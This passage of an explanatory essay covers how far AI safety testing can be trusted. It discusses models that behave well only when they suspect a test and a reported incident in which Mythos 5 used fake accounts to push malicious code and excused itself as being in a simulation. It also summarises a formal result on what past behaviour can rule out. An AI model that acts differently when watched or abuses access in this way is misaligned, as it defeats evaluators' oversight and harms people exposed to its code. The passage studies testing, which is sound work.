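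Testers could try to separate the two models by looking only at runs in which the model writes nothing about suspecting a test. In 1,000 runs there would be about 40 of these. The first model would misbehave in about 12 of them and the second in one. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The 40 runs may also be unusual in some other way, such as having easier tasks that give less reason to cheat.

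Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. Mythos 5 used the excuse that it was in a simulation on the real internet too, so bad behaviour in a test still counts against a model that gives that excuse. There is no similar evidence that a model that behaves well when it suspects a test will also do so in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether newer models did better in re-creations of the British incident because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The scores alone fit both explanations.

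### What past behaviour can rule out

An agent that never suspects it is being tested can still surprise people who have watched it for a long time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an observer can prove about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect, and that it takes whichever action the model predicts will score best. They also assume that the model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the results of every available action in the training environment. The observer can see those results and the score, but not the model.

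Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. B cures all of these patients and A cures half. A hospital then wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The drug changes nothing for the 40%, so the AI's predictions for them must match what happened in training. The AI has never seen the other 60% at that blood pressure, so its model could predict anything for them, from no cures to all cures.

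| Treatment | Cures already settled by training | Cure rate the AI might expect with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 in every 100 patients | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40 in every 100 patients | 40% to 100% |

The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the training results exactly. In the first, B cures 80% of patients and A cures 20%. In the second, A cures 80% and B cures 40%.

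The observer can rule out treatment A only if the worst case for B is better than the best case for A:

P_B(z, cured) > P_A(z, cured) + 1 − P_A(z).

Here z is the condition the change imposes, in this case the blood pressure. P_B(z, cured) is the share of all training patients who had that blood pressure and recovered on B. The term 1 − P_A(z) is the share who did not have it. As far as the observer knows, A might cure all of them.

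Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 training patients given each treatment already had that blood pressure, and that B cured 80 of those 90 while A cured 30. The AI must then expect B to cure between 80% and 90% of patients and A between 30% and 40%, so the observer can be sure that it will not choose A.

By the inequality, if the actions do not affect how common the condition is, the observer can rule out an action only when the condition held in more than half of the training cases. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only which part of the environment the change affects, the observer cannot rule out any action, however much training data there is. Watching the agent in several environments helps, because each one fills in some of the missing cases.

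They also relax the assumptions by supposing that the AI has learned a goal of its own that only resembles the score. In one version of the example, when the score indicates health, the AI's own goal agrees at least 90% of the time. The AI might then expect B to do as much as 64 percentage points worse than A, up from 40 in the original example. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the score, the training results are no help in predicting what the AI will do. An observer of the parcel robot would be in this position if the robot might have learned any goal at all.

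These results concern what an observer can prove, so an action the observer cannot rule out may still be very unlikely. They also cover only evidence from behaviour. Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity, or who know how its developer trained it, may be able to rule out some possibilities.

The inequality can also be applied loosely to suspicion of being tested, although Bellot and colleagues do not do so. The condition would then be that the agent does not suspect a test. If that held in only 4% of test cases, far below the halfway mark, testers could not tell from the other 96% how an unsuspecting agent would act. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the share would stay at 4%. The testers would need tests that the agent does not suspect, or records of real use.

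### A caged weevil and a tested model

Cages change what insects eat, but biologists know roughly how. Hunger and lack of choice usually widen an insect's diet, so if it refuses a plant in a cage, it will probably leave that plant alone outdoors. An AI model, unlike a weevil, may respond to signs that it is being tested. This could make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so testers of AI models have no equivalent rule.

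Biologists also have a reasonable idea of which plants to test first. Relatedness is an imperfect guide, and chemistry is sometimes a better one, but biologists can measure both before releasing the insect. Nobody has a comparable measure of which situations are similar for an AI agent. Anthropic had tested many cybersecurity exercises before Mythos 5 went wrong in one. That exercise differed from the others because it mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution, and ordinary programming tasks can have both features.

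In other respects models are much easier to test. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one line of a prompt, and replay a recorded run from any point. A model's weights also stay the same until somebody retrains it, whereas a released weevil's descendants may differ from the insects in the trial.

Anthropic has made the simulated scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests and is adding runs with thousands of steps and groups of agents. Most of these additions respond to problems that have already occurred, as if regulators had added native thistles to the test list after 1997. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.
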